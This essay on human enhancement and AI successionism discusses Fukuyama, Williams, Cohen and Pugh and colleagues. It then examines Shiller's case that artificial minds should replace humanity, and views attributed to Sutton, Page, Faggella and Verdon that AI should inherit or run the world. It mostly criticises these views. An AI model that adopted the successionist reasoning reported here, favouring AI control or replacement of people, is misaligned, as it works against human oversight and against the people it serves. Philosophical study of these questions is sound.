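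One objection from the President's Council on Bioethics applies particularly well to intelligence. Parents who want a better child must decide what she should be better at, and good qualities can conflict, as obedience can with independence, or reverence with scepticism. The Council lists "partial ends" among its main concerns, and IQ is a partial end that is tempting to pursue because it is expressed as a number. Parents who choose among five embryos by IQ alone cannot also choose by anything else, such as the risk of heart disease. This is a good reason not to select for intelligence alone, just as it is a good reason for schools not to care only about exam results, but it doesn't show that being more intelligent is bad.

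### Factor X

Fukuyama's main argument concerns equal rights. He thinks human dignity rests on reason, language, moral choice, emotion and other qualities coming together in a human whole, which he calls Factor X, rather than on any one of them. In his view, human rights and solidarity depend on our sharing this whole, and he fears that tampering with human nature would undermine them. Buchanan, by contrast, thinks one capacity, the ability to reason about what to do and answer for it, is enough for equal status.

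Hughes suggests that Fukuyama's refusal to break Factor X into parts helps Fukuyama's argument. If human nature consisted of self-awareness, empathy and abstract thought, people could improve each of these and become better citizens, even if they also had green skin and four arms. Hughes adds that people four feet tall already feel solidarity with people seven feet tall, so he doubts that raising everyone's intelligence together would divide people.

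The Christian Century's reviewer agreed with Fukuyama that rights need a basis in human nature, since otherwise they depend on prejudice and political convenience. But the reviewer thought Factor X was too thin, and asked about faith, hope and love.

The reviewer's point about roots is a fair reply to Hughes, who would base solidarity on recognising that others have self-awareness, feelings and thoughts like our own. A newborn baby has little self-awareness, so Fukuyama has a good reason not to stake everything on one or two abilities. (Hughes also calls his opponents "human-racists" and links their ideas to the Unabomber's, which doesn't help his case. Fukuyama wants to protect equal rights, whatever one thinks of his method.)

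But Fukuyama's argument is seriously weakened by leaving Factor X undefined, because nobody can tell what would destroy Factor X. Hughes writes that Fukuyama and the Council think people already cross the line with Ritalin, antidepressants and embryo testing, while other critics draw it at superintelligent immortals. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling and nutrition, among other things. Some of the rise may reflect familiarity with tests rather than greater ability. Still, people's claim to equal rights did not weaken as their scores rose, so it is hard to believe that another five or seven points would endanger it.

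Factor X is more convincing as a reason for caution about radical enhancement. If we don't know which features of the mind allow people to recognise each other as equals, it would be rash to make large changes to many mental features at once.

### In God's image

For many religious people, the answer is obvious. Fukuyama (2002), in *Sorry Our Souls Just Died*, summarises the Christian view that human dignity comes from being made in God's image. On this view, using biotechnology to bring about what the writer C. S. Lewis called the "abolition of man" violates God's will. Fukuyama doesn't think religion is the only basis for valuing humanity, and he doubts that Lewis or Huxley thought so.

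The argument needs two premises, that God gave human beings a special dignity and that they have no right to remake what he made. *Dignitas personae*, the 2008 Catholic instruction that condemns selecting embryos, also supplies the second premise. It objects to genetic engineering meant to improve people rather than cure them, which it sees as an attempt to take the Creator's place. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, mostly concerns the first premise. It says that a person's worth depends on being made in God's image, not on skills or cognitive achievements. It also describes human intelligence as involving the body, relationships with others and a search for truth, so that a machine that performs the same tasks does not have the same intelligence.

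But if dignity doesn't depend on ability, gaining ability can't take it away. A woman with an IQ of 200 bears God's image as much as a man with an IQ of 70. The teaching is therefore a strong objection to ranking people by their scores, and to James Watson's talk of the "lower ten percent", but not to raising the scores.

This leaves the second premise, and it is hard to know which changes God has forbidden. Churches have run schools and hospitals for centuries, so they clearly don't think people should stay as they were at birth. A believer can answer that a teacher develops the nature God gave a child, while a genetic engineer replaces it with another. On that view, a Christian may reject gene editing but accept a pill that helps her concentrate. People who don't share the faith have no religious reason to accept the distinction.

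### Dignity without limits

Dignity can also mean an admirable quality that some people have more of than others. In *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), Bostrom argues that beings other than humans can have dignity in this sense. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who found dignity in cats, elephants and landscapes. If a cat can have it, a posthuman presumably can too. In his 2005 paper, Bostrom writes that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, but that our extended abilities haven't made us base or unworthy.

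Bostrom imagines a "Plastic World" whose inhabitants can remake themselves and their surroundings at will. In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), the political scientist Charles Rubin says he thinks this world would have appalled Kolnai, for whom dignity lies more in enduring what happens to us than in getting what we want. Rubin concludes that the inhabitants could have no dignity, because they would never have to endure anything they had not chosen. Bostrom hopes that they would choose to restrain themselves. Rubin doubts it, because kings and conquerors who showed mercy usually had some outside reason to, such as religion or the thought that their luck might change.

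This is a good objection to omnipotence, but intelligence doesn't make anyone omnipotent. However clever a posthuman became, she could not decide which theorems were true, or make someone love her of his own accord. Rubin also has to explain why medicine is different. Some people must have borne smallpox with great dignity, but nobody thinks eradicating it was a loss. He could reply that there will always be enough other troubles, but posthumans could say the same until they came very close to living in the Plastic World.

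Kass's claim that some human goods depend on human limits is harder to dismiss when the good is the relationship between parents and children. He asks what would happen to it if people never aged and a son never surpassed his father in strength. Radical cognitive enhancement could cause the opposite problem. If each generation were far more intelligent than the one before, a father might have nothing left to teach his daughter by the time she was six, and might never again understand what interested her most. Schooling has already done something like this on a small scale, as many parents who could not read sent their children to school knowing the children would develop interests the family could not share. Those parents presumably thought it was worth it, but they could still talk to their children about almost everything else.

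## May we favour humanity simply because it is our own kind?

Kass and Fukuyama both try to show that human nature is good, but a posthuman might have any good quality they name. People don't usually love things for being the best available, though. A mother doesn't love her son because he compares well with other boys, and she wouldn't swap him for a better one. Perhaps people can value humanity in the same way, because it is theirs. Someone who takes this view can admit that evolution produced humans by accident, that humans are often cruel and envious, and even that posthumans would be better.

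### Williams and the human point of view

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in his lecture *The Human Prejudice* (2008). He starts with the old belief that humans have some definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human excellence believed this, and so did Martin Luther, who thought humans were wretched but believed their wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Williams thinks people who feel insignificant when they consider the size of the universe make a similar assumption, because they imagine that it has judged us unimportant. He believes the universe has no point of view, so we can be neither important nor unimportant to it.

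From our own point of view, though, human beings matter a great deal. Williams says that people who treat humans differently from other animals need only claim that humans are more important to us, not that they are more important absolutely. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without needing to know anything else about them.

Peter Singer calls this preference speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. He thinks killing a being is more serious when it is a person, meaning roughly that it is rational and aware of itself as existing over time, and that we should ask whether each individual has these qualities. Williams asks why these qualities should matter when being human doesn't. Answering that we admire and encourage them returns us to the human point of view, while answering that the universe is simply better for containing them returns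 us to the cosmic one.

This is less of a dilemma than it looks, because someone can think that pain is bad wherever it occurs without believing that it matters to the universe. Williams has a separate reply to utilitarians such as Singer, who care ultimately about suffering. Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams says that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and would want to annihilate the planet. That may be so, but people can try to reduce suffering without feeling it themselves, as a doctor can with every patient's pain.

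Williams is more persuasive about where complete impartiality might lead. He imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. If the aliens then concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone, the collaborators might have to agree, because by their own standards any reluctance could be another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

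A similar choice can arise without aliens. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) combine the principle that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain with the guess that an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they would count for at least as much as 10 trillion people, over a thousand times the world's population. They also consider the principle that any being that can deliberate consciously as well as we can deserves at least equal rights, which could soon apply to a great many AI systems. They don't say whether we should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them. We can reasonably doubt a principle that would require humanity to live mainly for the sake of insects, although we have an obvious interest in the answer.

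Williams ends by warning that hopes for self-improvement can come close to self-hatred. He thinks people who try to improve humanity until a higher authority could approve of every part of it will either deceive themselves that they have succeeded or despise themselves for failing. This describes some people who want to replace humanity well, but it hardly fits someone who wants a better memory.

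### Is it like racism?

Williams distinguishes the human prejudice from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought "he's black" was enough of a reason, so they made false claims about black people's intelligence or morals. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without that support. Williams also points out that animals can't argue with us, so the only question we can ask about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced.

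Savulescu, one of Williams's main critics, replies to the first point with two colleagues in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They argue that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason that needs no support, and that most racists gave further reasons only by an accident of history. Humans have never had to defend their preference for humans to anyone else, because they know of no other creature that can understand such a defence, whereas the victims of racism could always answer back.

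I find this convincing. Racism would be no better if racists stopped trying to justify it, and we may lack a further reason for favouring humans only because nobody has ever demanded one. Williams himself concedes that, even given the difference he describes, favouring humans could still be a prejudice.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) also dispute what the burning building shows. They think we would feel much less need to send all the help we could if the human beings inside were permanently unconscious. In their view, Williams's example moves us because we assume that the people in the building are persons in Singer's sense. They think we should save a kindly extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person rather than a permanently unconscious human, but that we might be allowed to save an ordinary human rather than the extraterrestrial.

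These cases suggest that being a person matters much more than being human, but that being human may still count for something. It may count for more than the cases suggest, since firefighters would go to great lengths to save a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia, and neither is clearly a person by Singer's definition. Williams's view explains this easily, while Singer has to explain it another way, perhaps by appealing to the interests of the baby's parents or the man's family.

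### Cohen's reasons for keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it.

In the first, which Cohen calls particular valuing, we value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose architects could build a more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and building on its site. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would replace it. Cohen thinks we have a reason to keep the existing pyramid, because we value the pyramid itself and not only its beauty.

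The second is personal valuing, in which a thing matters to someone because of their relationship to it. A family might keep a dining table that barely stands because a much-loved relative built it, though the table might be worthless to anyone else.

Cohen applies both ideas to human beings. If genetic manipulation could eliminate envy, he would not want it to remove all our bad features, partly because he thinks they belong to the package that makes humans the creatures we cherish. He thinks we have reason to preserve human beings both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us".

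Cohen avoids the problem that troubled Kass and Fukuyama, because he doesn't need to show that evolution gave us an especially good nature. If it had given us a different one, he would favour keeping that. But by the same reasoning, if posthumans replaced us, they would become the existing valuable things, and Cohen's bias would favour keeping them even if someone could bring humanity back.

In an earlier paper, *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu test how much it matters that a thing already exists. Suppose Michelangelo had made his *David* from a unique piece of material, and could later have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful sculpture of Eve. They think he should have left *David* alone. Now suppose he has just finished *Eve* when he thinks of something better to make from the same material. Destroying *Eve* seems much more acceptable,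 even though it exists just as much as *David* does. The difference is that people have admired *David* for centuries. If that is right, most of the force of Cohen's argument comes from people's history with a thing, which makes "they are us" the stronger of his two reasons.

Cohen concedes that greater value can outweigh the bias, but says we should still regret what we have lost when it does. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. But he says that justice always comes first, which may commit him to more enhancement than he would like. Cohen was an egalitarian who thought nobody should be worse off through bad luck, and people get their genes by luck. The 2013 paper argues that he should therefore support enhancing people who were unlucky in their genes.

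Critics also suspect that his bias is only status quo bias, a preference for the present state merely because it is present. But his bias doesn't commit him to opposing every change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. The 2013 paper points out that the college installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, but might lose it by turning the chapel into a gym. The paper also argues that people need not be disloyal to something when they try to improve it. A husband who leaves his wife for someone cleverer is disloyal, but one who takes a drug to cure his own jealousy may be trying to save their marriage.

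Cohen was less relaxed about replacing the human body. He describes a man who gradually exchanges the defective parts of his body, including some of his brain, for perfect artificial ones, and calls the scenario "ghastly". But people already have artificial hips and heart valves, and few of us find that ghastly, so our unease is probably about replacing the brain.

### Partiality and shared history

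Pugh and colleagues think these ideas are better based on the common view that we may favour those close to us than on a special theory of value. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, you may save your brother. But if the one person is a stranger, sharing your race doesn't justify saving him instead of the two. One explanation is that your relationship with your brother is valuable in itself, while sharing a race isn't. The question is whether sharing a species is more like having a brother or more like sharing a race.

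They borrow an answer from Thomas Hurka, who has defended partiality towards one's own nation. Hurka thinks this partiality rests partly on a shared history and partly on the good that history has produced. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but an evil one, so it gives them no reason to favour each other. A perfect copy of a man's wife would have all her good qualities but no history with him, so he would have no reason to favour the copy. Most citizens of a country never meet, but together they may have built something as valuable as a national health service.

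Humanity also has a shared history. Over many generations, humans developed the capacities that make them persons and used those capacities to produce science and art. Chimpanzees share an earlier part of this history, and dogs have taken part in some of the later part, but no other species was involved in developing those capacities. Humans have also done great evil together, but Pugh and colleagues think the good outweighs it.

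A racist could tell a similar story about his own race and its art and science, but he would be leaving out how much every people has borrowed from others, and that many of the achievements he is proud of depended on work by people he wants to exclude. Pugh and colleagues also allow partiality only once we have given everyone what we owe them as persons. That limit is important, but it wouldn't be enough on its own. A lifeguard who respected everybody's rights but always rescued swimmers of his own race first when he had to choose would still be a racist.

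Pugh and colleagues note that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, who developed the kind of account their proposal relies on, both doubt that it covers humanity as a whole, and accept that if it doesn't, favouring humanity may be just speciesism.

If the proposal does work, it is unclear how strong the partiality should be. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* treats it as a tie-breaker. Given a choice between saving 100 humans and saving 101 extraterrestrial persons, someone who favours humans only to break ties would save the extraterrestrials. Someone who gave each human 10 percent more weight would save the humans unless there were more than 110 extraterrestrials. But the same paper says we might be allowed to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, at least up to a point, which a tie-breaker could never permit. Perhaps partiality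 is stronger when a whole group is at stake. Many people hardly care which of their fellow citizens gets a job, but would care very much if their country ceased to exist.

Pugh and colleagues conclude that partiality for humanity can at most justify limits on enhancement. Protecting persons matters more, so partiality could not justify forbidding a treatment needed to prevent a catastrophe. It also doesn't count against longer lives, since ageing takes away many of the abilities that people value in being human. Enhancements within the normal range, such as a few extra IQ points, are also unlikely to break our connection with the past.

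But partiality has much more force against replacement. Nobody suffers by never coming into existence, so declining to create posthumans is unlike leaving someone in a fire. Even a weak preference for our own kind might therefore be enough to decide against creating them. Pugh and colleagues accept that partiality can give us reason to refuse to replace humans with posthumans, even if replacement would be clearly beneficial from an impartial point of view.

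### Swapping your family for better people

People now use the same idea against successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial minds to replace humanity. You would not kill or sterilise your family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and you can refuse without a theory of why your relatives are objectively better. Similarly, people can prefer their own species without proving that only biological creatures can have value. They could even be glad that artificial minds would survive if human extinction were inevitable, but still refuse to choose extinction.

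One objection is that a preference is not justified merely because it is natural. Many people have a natural urge to hurt those who oppose them, and they are right to suppress it. But most people who reflect on that urge wish they didn't have it, while few who reflect on their love for their family want to stop feeling it. For most people, attachment to humanity seems more like love of family.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that it would be just as wrong to kill or sterilise a family of strangers and replace them with better people. Most of our horror must come from what happens to the victims, not from their being *our* family. To test partiality by itself, we have to remove the violence. Suppose that people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, and that the last humans died old and content, leaving the world to artificial minds. In the family version, a couple's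 children decide not to have children and leave the house to a clever stranger. The couple might be very sad, but few people would say that anyone had wronged them.

So the family comparison gives people a reason to hope that humanity continues, but it is a much weaker objection to a replacement that everyone freely chose. Such a choice is hard to imagine, however. If a small group decided to replace humanity, it would be imposing its decision on billions of people who wanted their descendants to inherit the world. An impartial person has reason to oppose that as well, because those people's wishes count, while artificial minds that don't exist yet have no wish to be created. (Future humans don't exist yet either, so this argument protects the wishes of people alive today, and not any right of later generations to be born.)

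Another reply is that people can love those who are not related to them, as adoptive parents do. Someone might come to feel the same about an artificial successor after getting to know it. This is a reason not to assume that partiality must always exclude artificial minds, though it doesn't support handing the world over to minds that nobody has met.

### Who counts as our kind?

Every generation dies and leaves the world to its children, so anyone content with this already accepts a kind of succession. Opponents of replacement usually say that gradual change is different if each generation comes from the previous one and approves of the next. Our ape ancestors slowly became human. Suppose they had instead raised llamas for meat until the llamas became clever and morally admirable, peacefully sterilised the apes and took over. From the apes' point of view, this would be much worse than having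 human descendants, even if the llamas were as good as humans.

Pugh and colleagues make a similar point with a theory of personal identity. A man of 80 may remember nothing about being 20, but he remembers being 50, and at 50 he remembered being 20. On this theory, these overlapping links make him the same person he was at 20. In the same way, humanity might change beyond recognition and still be continuous with us. They conclude that partiality gives us reason to resist sudden and radical transformations, but not necessarily to keep humanity exactly as it is.

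Gradual change isn't necessarily acceptable, though. A glass tower in the middle of All Souls would spoil the college even if the builders took a century over it. Each generation's approval doesn't guarantee much either, because enhancement may change the values people use to judge it. Many adults are glad to hold opinions that would have horrified them at 20, and we can't tell from their satisfaction whether they have become wiser or only different. Gradual change could also be forced on a minority. If most people came to think that having an unenhanced child was a form of abuse, they might forbid it.

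*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* describes Nicholas Agar's distinction between being the same individual and keeping what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable. Living much longer need not change what a person cares about most, but having a vastly more powerful mind might. Descendants who no longer cared about friendship, for example, would be our kind only by ancestry. Enhanced descendants who still understood and valued much of what we do would have a far better claim to be our kind.

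It is less clear whether artificial minds could be our kind. According to Pugh and colleagues, the cultural and biological history that humans share matters morally, but belonging to the human species does not matter in itself. An artificial mind would lack the biological history, but it might have learned from human books and might do science and make art with us. It would have had no part in humanity's past achievements. A newborn baby has had no part in them either, though she has human ancestors and a human family to bring her up.

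Adoption suggests that ancestry is not essential to being one of us. An alien child who grew up in a human family, spoke their language and loved them would probably seem more like one of us than a human whom aliens had raised on a distant planet without any knowledge of Earth. Artificial minds might one day join humanity in the same way, if they were persons and capable of such relationships. But accepting them would not mean agreeing to let them replace the rest of humanity.

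## What is the argument that better minds should replace us?

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should let artificial minds take our place. Once engineers can build minds whose lives are much better than ours, he thinks the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do is to die out peacefully and leave them the planet. His argument needs five premises:

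1. We will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that human minds have, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for love.
2. We will be able to build them without human vices and frailties, so their lives can be much better than ours.
3. If a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
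4. Resources are finite, and they would support better lives if we spent them on artificial minds instead of human beings.
5. Humanity could die out in comfort, so the cost to us would be comparatively low.

Shiller mostly takes the claims about engineering for granted, though he sketches an argument for artificial consciousness. Neurons seem to control everything we do. If artificial parts can do the same job, a creature made of them would behave as we do, and we would have much the same reasons to think it had experiences as we have for thinking animals do. Engineers would also not have to copy our flaws. We age, want things we cannot have and treat outsiders cruelly because evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy.

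Such a clean start looks harder now than it did in 2017. Developers train today's AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes our cruelty and prejudice, and they do not choose each of the systems' traits. Later methods may give them more control.

### From not harming to benefiting

Most people agree that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small economic gain. The non-identity problem makes it hard to explain why, because the people who suffer would never have been born under a different energy policy. Shiller concludes that it must be wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, not because it makes any particular person worse off.

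Suppose we could score how well a life goes on a scale from 0 to 100. One generation burns cheap coal, and later generations have lives that score 50 when they could have scored 80. Another generation inherits a world in which future lives will score 50, and declines to make an easy improvement that would raise them to 80. Both generations had the same two futures to choose from. Shiller thinks that if the first did wrong, the second is hard to excuse.

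Someone might answer that causing a bad future is worse than allowing one. Shiller doubts that this distinction matters in itself, and suspects it seems to matter only because people who cause harm intend it more often than people who allow it. Someone might also answer that we have a duty not to make the future worse than the one we are already headed for. Shiller replies that when everything depends on what we decide, we may not be headed for any particular future.

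He also argues, on practical grounds, that we could hardly adopt any policy with large long-term effects if we had strong reasons to avoid doing harm and no reason to do good, since almost any such policy will do some harm as well as some good.

Neither argument is enough to establish his conclusion. The climate example may be so clear only because it leaves people badly off. If we change the scores to 80 and 95, it is much less obvious that a generation does wrong by leaving its successors at 80. Perhaps we owe future people a good life, whoever they turn out to be, but not the best life anyone could have. The argument about policies shows only that benefits to the future have some weight, not that they have enough to justify ending humanity.

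The argument therefore depends most on the duty to benefit future generations. Shiller points out that new evidence could force people to reconsider if they reject his conclusion only because they doubt that machines can be conscious. But someone who thinks we owe our successors no more than a good life can accept all of his predictions about engineering and still deny that we have a duty to let better minds replace us.

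Shiller also draws on Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favour the artificial one. Savulescu need not accept this extension, since he and his colleagues think partiality can justify refusing replacement. Shiller prefers his own principle because it counts every later generation. If artificial minds could sustain a utopia forever, the benefits would keep accumulating.

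### A voluntary extinction

Shiller suggests that humanity could be replaced gradually, with each generation much smaller than the one before. He would not ask anyone to commit suicide, forbid people to have children, or force replacement on those who oppose it. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to refuse.

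These limits make the proposal much less frightening, but they also make extinction unlikely, because nearly everyone would have to agree to it and keep agreeing. Suppose 99 percent of people had no children, but the other 1 percent, about 80 million people, had three per couple, and so did their descendants. Each generation would be one and a half times the size of the last, and the twelfth would contain about 10 billion people.

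The claim that replacement would require little sacrifice is also doubtful. A couple who long for grandchildren lose something if humanity ends, however comfortable their old age. Shiller could reply that this loss is small compared with a permanent utopia, and his principle only requires the sacrifice to be *comparatively* small. But almost any sacrifice is small compared with a permanent utopia, so the condition would give people alive today very little protection.

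It is also unclear why finite resources require extinction. Suppose an artificial life scores 80, a human life scores 50, and the artificial mind uses a tenth of the resources. Replacing one human would make room for ten artificial minds with a total score of 800. Most of that gain comes from efficiency rather than better lives. Someone who cared only about the total would even replace the human with ten minds scoring 10 each, since they add up to 100. Shiller avoids this by requiring that the artificial lives be significantly better than ours, but he doesn't say which theory of our duties to the future he relies on, and efficiency is irrelevant if only the quality of each life matters.

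Minds that need no food or air might also live away from Earth. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that learned to use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans.

### Shiller's replies to objections

One objection is that imperfection makes our lives better, which is related to Kass's view that some human goods depend on human limits. Shiller accepts that overcoming obstacles is valuable, but thinks we are very unlikely to have ended up with just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that becoming solvent will mean more to them later. If some imperfections do improve a life, engineers could build creatures that have them, even gambling problems or neurotic insecurities.

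This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human limits are ideal as they are. But being born prone to addiction is bad luck for which nobody is to blame, whereas a creature whose designers made it a gambler for its own good might reasonably resent them.

Another objection is that we could instead perfect human beings through radical enhancement. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch. Our traits result from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing a flaw may cause a larger problem elsewhere, and a perfected human would still need food and space. He also wrote that artificial intelligence was advancing much faster than our ability to cure our own failings. That is still true of what AI systems can do, but his argument depends on whether they could be happy, which this progress doesn't show.

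The last objection Shiller considers is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He thinks artificial minds could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that humanity has been terrible for natural diversity. Without us, much of the Earth could return to its natural state. He also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives to make the world more varied. If the human species has a value of its own, he says, a token number of people in small communities would preserve it.

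That last concession changes the conclusion, because humanity would not be extinct if a few human communities remained. The appeal to nature is also awkward, because Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should eradicate *all* animal life and give its resources to artificial minds, since wild animals suffer so much. He can still offer a restored wilderness to people who value one, but his own reasoning implies that it too should soon be replaced.

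Shiller admits that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we can make artificial minds, or that we could know we had made them, and he calls this very reasonable. They could identify something irreplaceable in us, though he thinks choosing naturalness would be ad hoc. Or they could hold that we owe future generations little, which he considers extreme. A less extreme option is to hold that we owe them a good life but not the best possible one.

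### Inevitable, permissible or desirable?

Shiller argues that replacement would be good. Others argue that it is inevitable, or that it would be permissible to allow it, and many of them move between these claims without noticing.

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he suggests that the universe was always going to produce AI at this stage, "in which case it should be embraced". But nothing is good merely because it is inevitable. Everyone will die, and people still try to delay it. Even if machines were certain to replace us eventually, it would matter greatly whether they did so in 20 years or in 1,000.

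Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) gives Sutton's reasons for expecting AI to succeed humans. He argues that the world has no consensus about what to do, that researchers will eventually create true intelligence, that it will surpass ours, and that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. The claim about power is the most doubtful. Humans did gain power over chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people seldom run countries. A lack of consensus also doesn't always prevent cooperation, since rival governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

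Sutton also warns against centralised control of AI based on fear. If nobody could prevent succession, he would have less need to argue against trying, although he could say that a failed attempt would do harm. Separately, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He would be right if those systems were persons, but a duty to let them live freely would not oblige us to let them replace us.

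Replacement could also be desirable without being permissible, or the reverse. The world might be better if a rich man with no family gave his mansion to three homeless families, but it would still be wrong to throw him out. A couple is free not to have children, but it doesn't follow that the world would be better if everyone did the same.

*Alignment and succession*, an essay that credits the researcher Andrew Critch with naming successionism, distinguishes replacing humans as decision-makers from replacing them as the beings whose experiences give the world its value. Sutton's argument about power concerns the first kind of replacement, and Shiller's argument concerns the second. If AI systems governed well and billions of humans lived happily under them, Sutton's prediction would have come true, but Shiller's proposal would not have been carried out.

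### Other advocates of succession

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to our children. He expected them to outgrow us, and humanity to fade away like parents in old age. This is mainly a prediction, but a cheerful one. Its appeal rests on pride in the machines as our own, rather than on the impartiality between humans and machines that Shiller argues for.

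Google co-founder Larry Page is the most famous supposed successionist, although the evidence about his views is secondhand. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, he called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, according to a news report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). *Life 3.0* describes him arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* adds that he thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. A longer quotation in Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) has Page expecting that the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free.

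Musk's own account is harsher. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. That view is very different from expecting free digital minds to treat us well. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk telling the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission to benefit mankind, and the story suited his case, so it deserves some caution.

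Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants the ultimate moral aim of building artificial general intelligence to be the creation of a "worthy successor". He defines this, in a passage Torres quotes, as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. He therefore has a reason to oppose creating an unworthy successor, even a very powerful one.

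Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. On this view, the best we can do is help by developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Astral Codex Ten notes that an e/acc website also describes technological and capitalist progress as inevitable, which makes it unclear why progress needs our help.

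Suppose the successors were brilliant but felt nothing. Shiller would have no reason to give them the planet, since nobody would be living the better lives. Faggella's definition would probably exclude them too, because it requires moral value. Verdon's faith in ever more intelligent systems doesn't obviously exclude them. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) attributes to Page a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete for resources and the best wins. That future doesn't obviously exclude them either, because a mind might win the competition without feeling anything.

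Torres calls all such views "pro-extinctionism" and distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who calls our posthuman descendants "human" can therefore claim to oppose human extinction while caring only about the final kind. This is a useful warning, but Torres applies the label too broadly. Torres includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, who said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. His statement is startling, but it does not imply that he thinks this is the only way or that anyone should sacrifice humanity.

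### The successionists in 2025 and 2026

Faggella held symposiums on worthy successors in San Francisco in June 2025 and at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Sigal Samuel attended the New York event for Vox. Faggella drew loud applause there when he said that consciousness might be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity was a torch carrying its flame but perhaps not the best one.

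Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what they wanted. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. By that reasoning, humanity would live on nearly as well in a library, which also preserves human text. His argument also fits badly with Shiller's hope for minds free of human vices, because AI systems learn those vices from human text too.

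Vox says that successionism is "not a fringe view", and mentions that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium. But attending doesn't show support. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended, and he told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Vox also counts the investor Marc Andreessen as a supporter because he listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he may only like their enthusiasm for technology.

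According to *Alignment and succession*, successionists are still few but increasingly influential among the people who build AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes a smaller group of researchers with "successionist-lite" views, who don't mind whether humans or AI systems run things, or would even prefer AI systems to. Nobody seems to have counted them. Even a small group could matter, because few people know how to build the most advanced systems.

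In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that ideas like this spread because they relieve the tensions people feel about building AI. Someone who fears that her work might end humanity could take comfort in believing that this would be progress. Shiller attributes opposition to his conclusion to the bias of creatures attached to their own existence. Both may be right about people's motives, but neither explanation shows whether replacement would be good.

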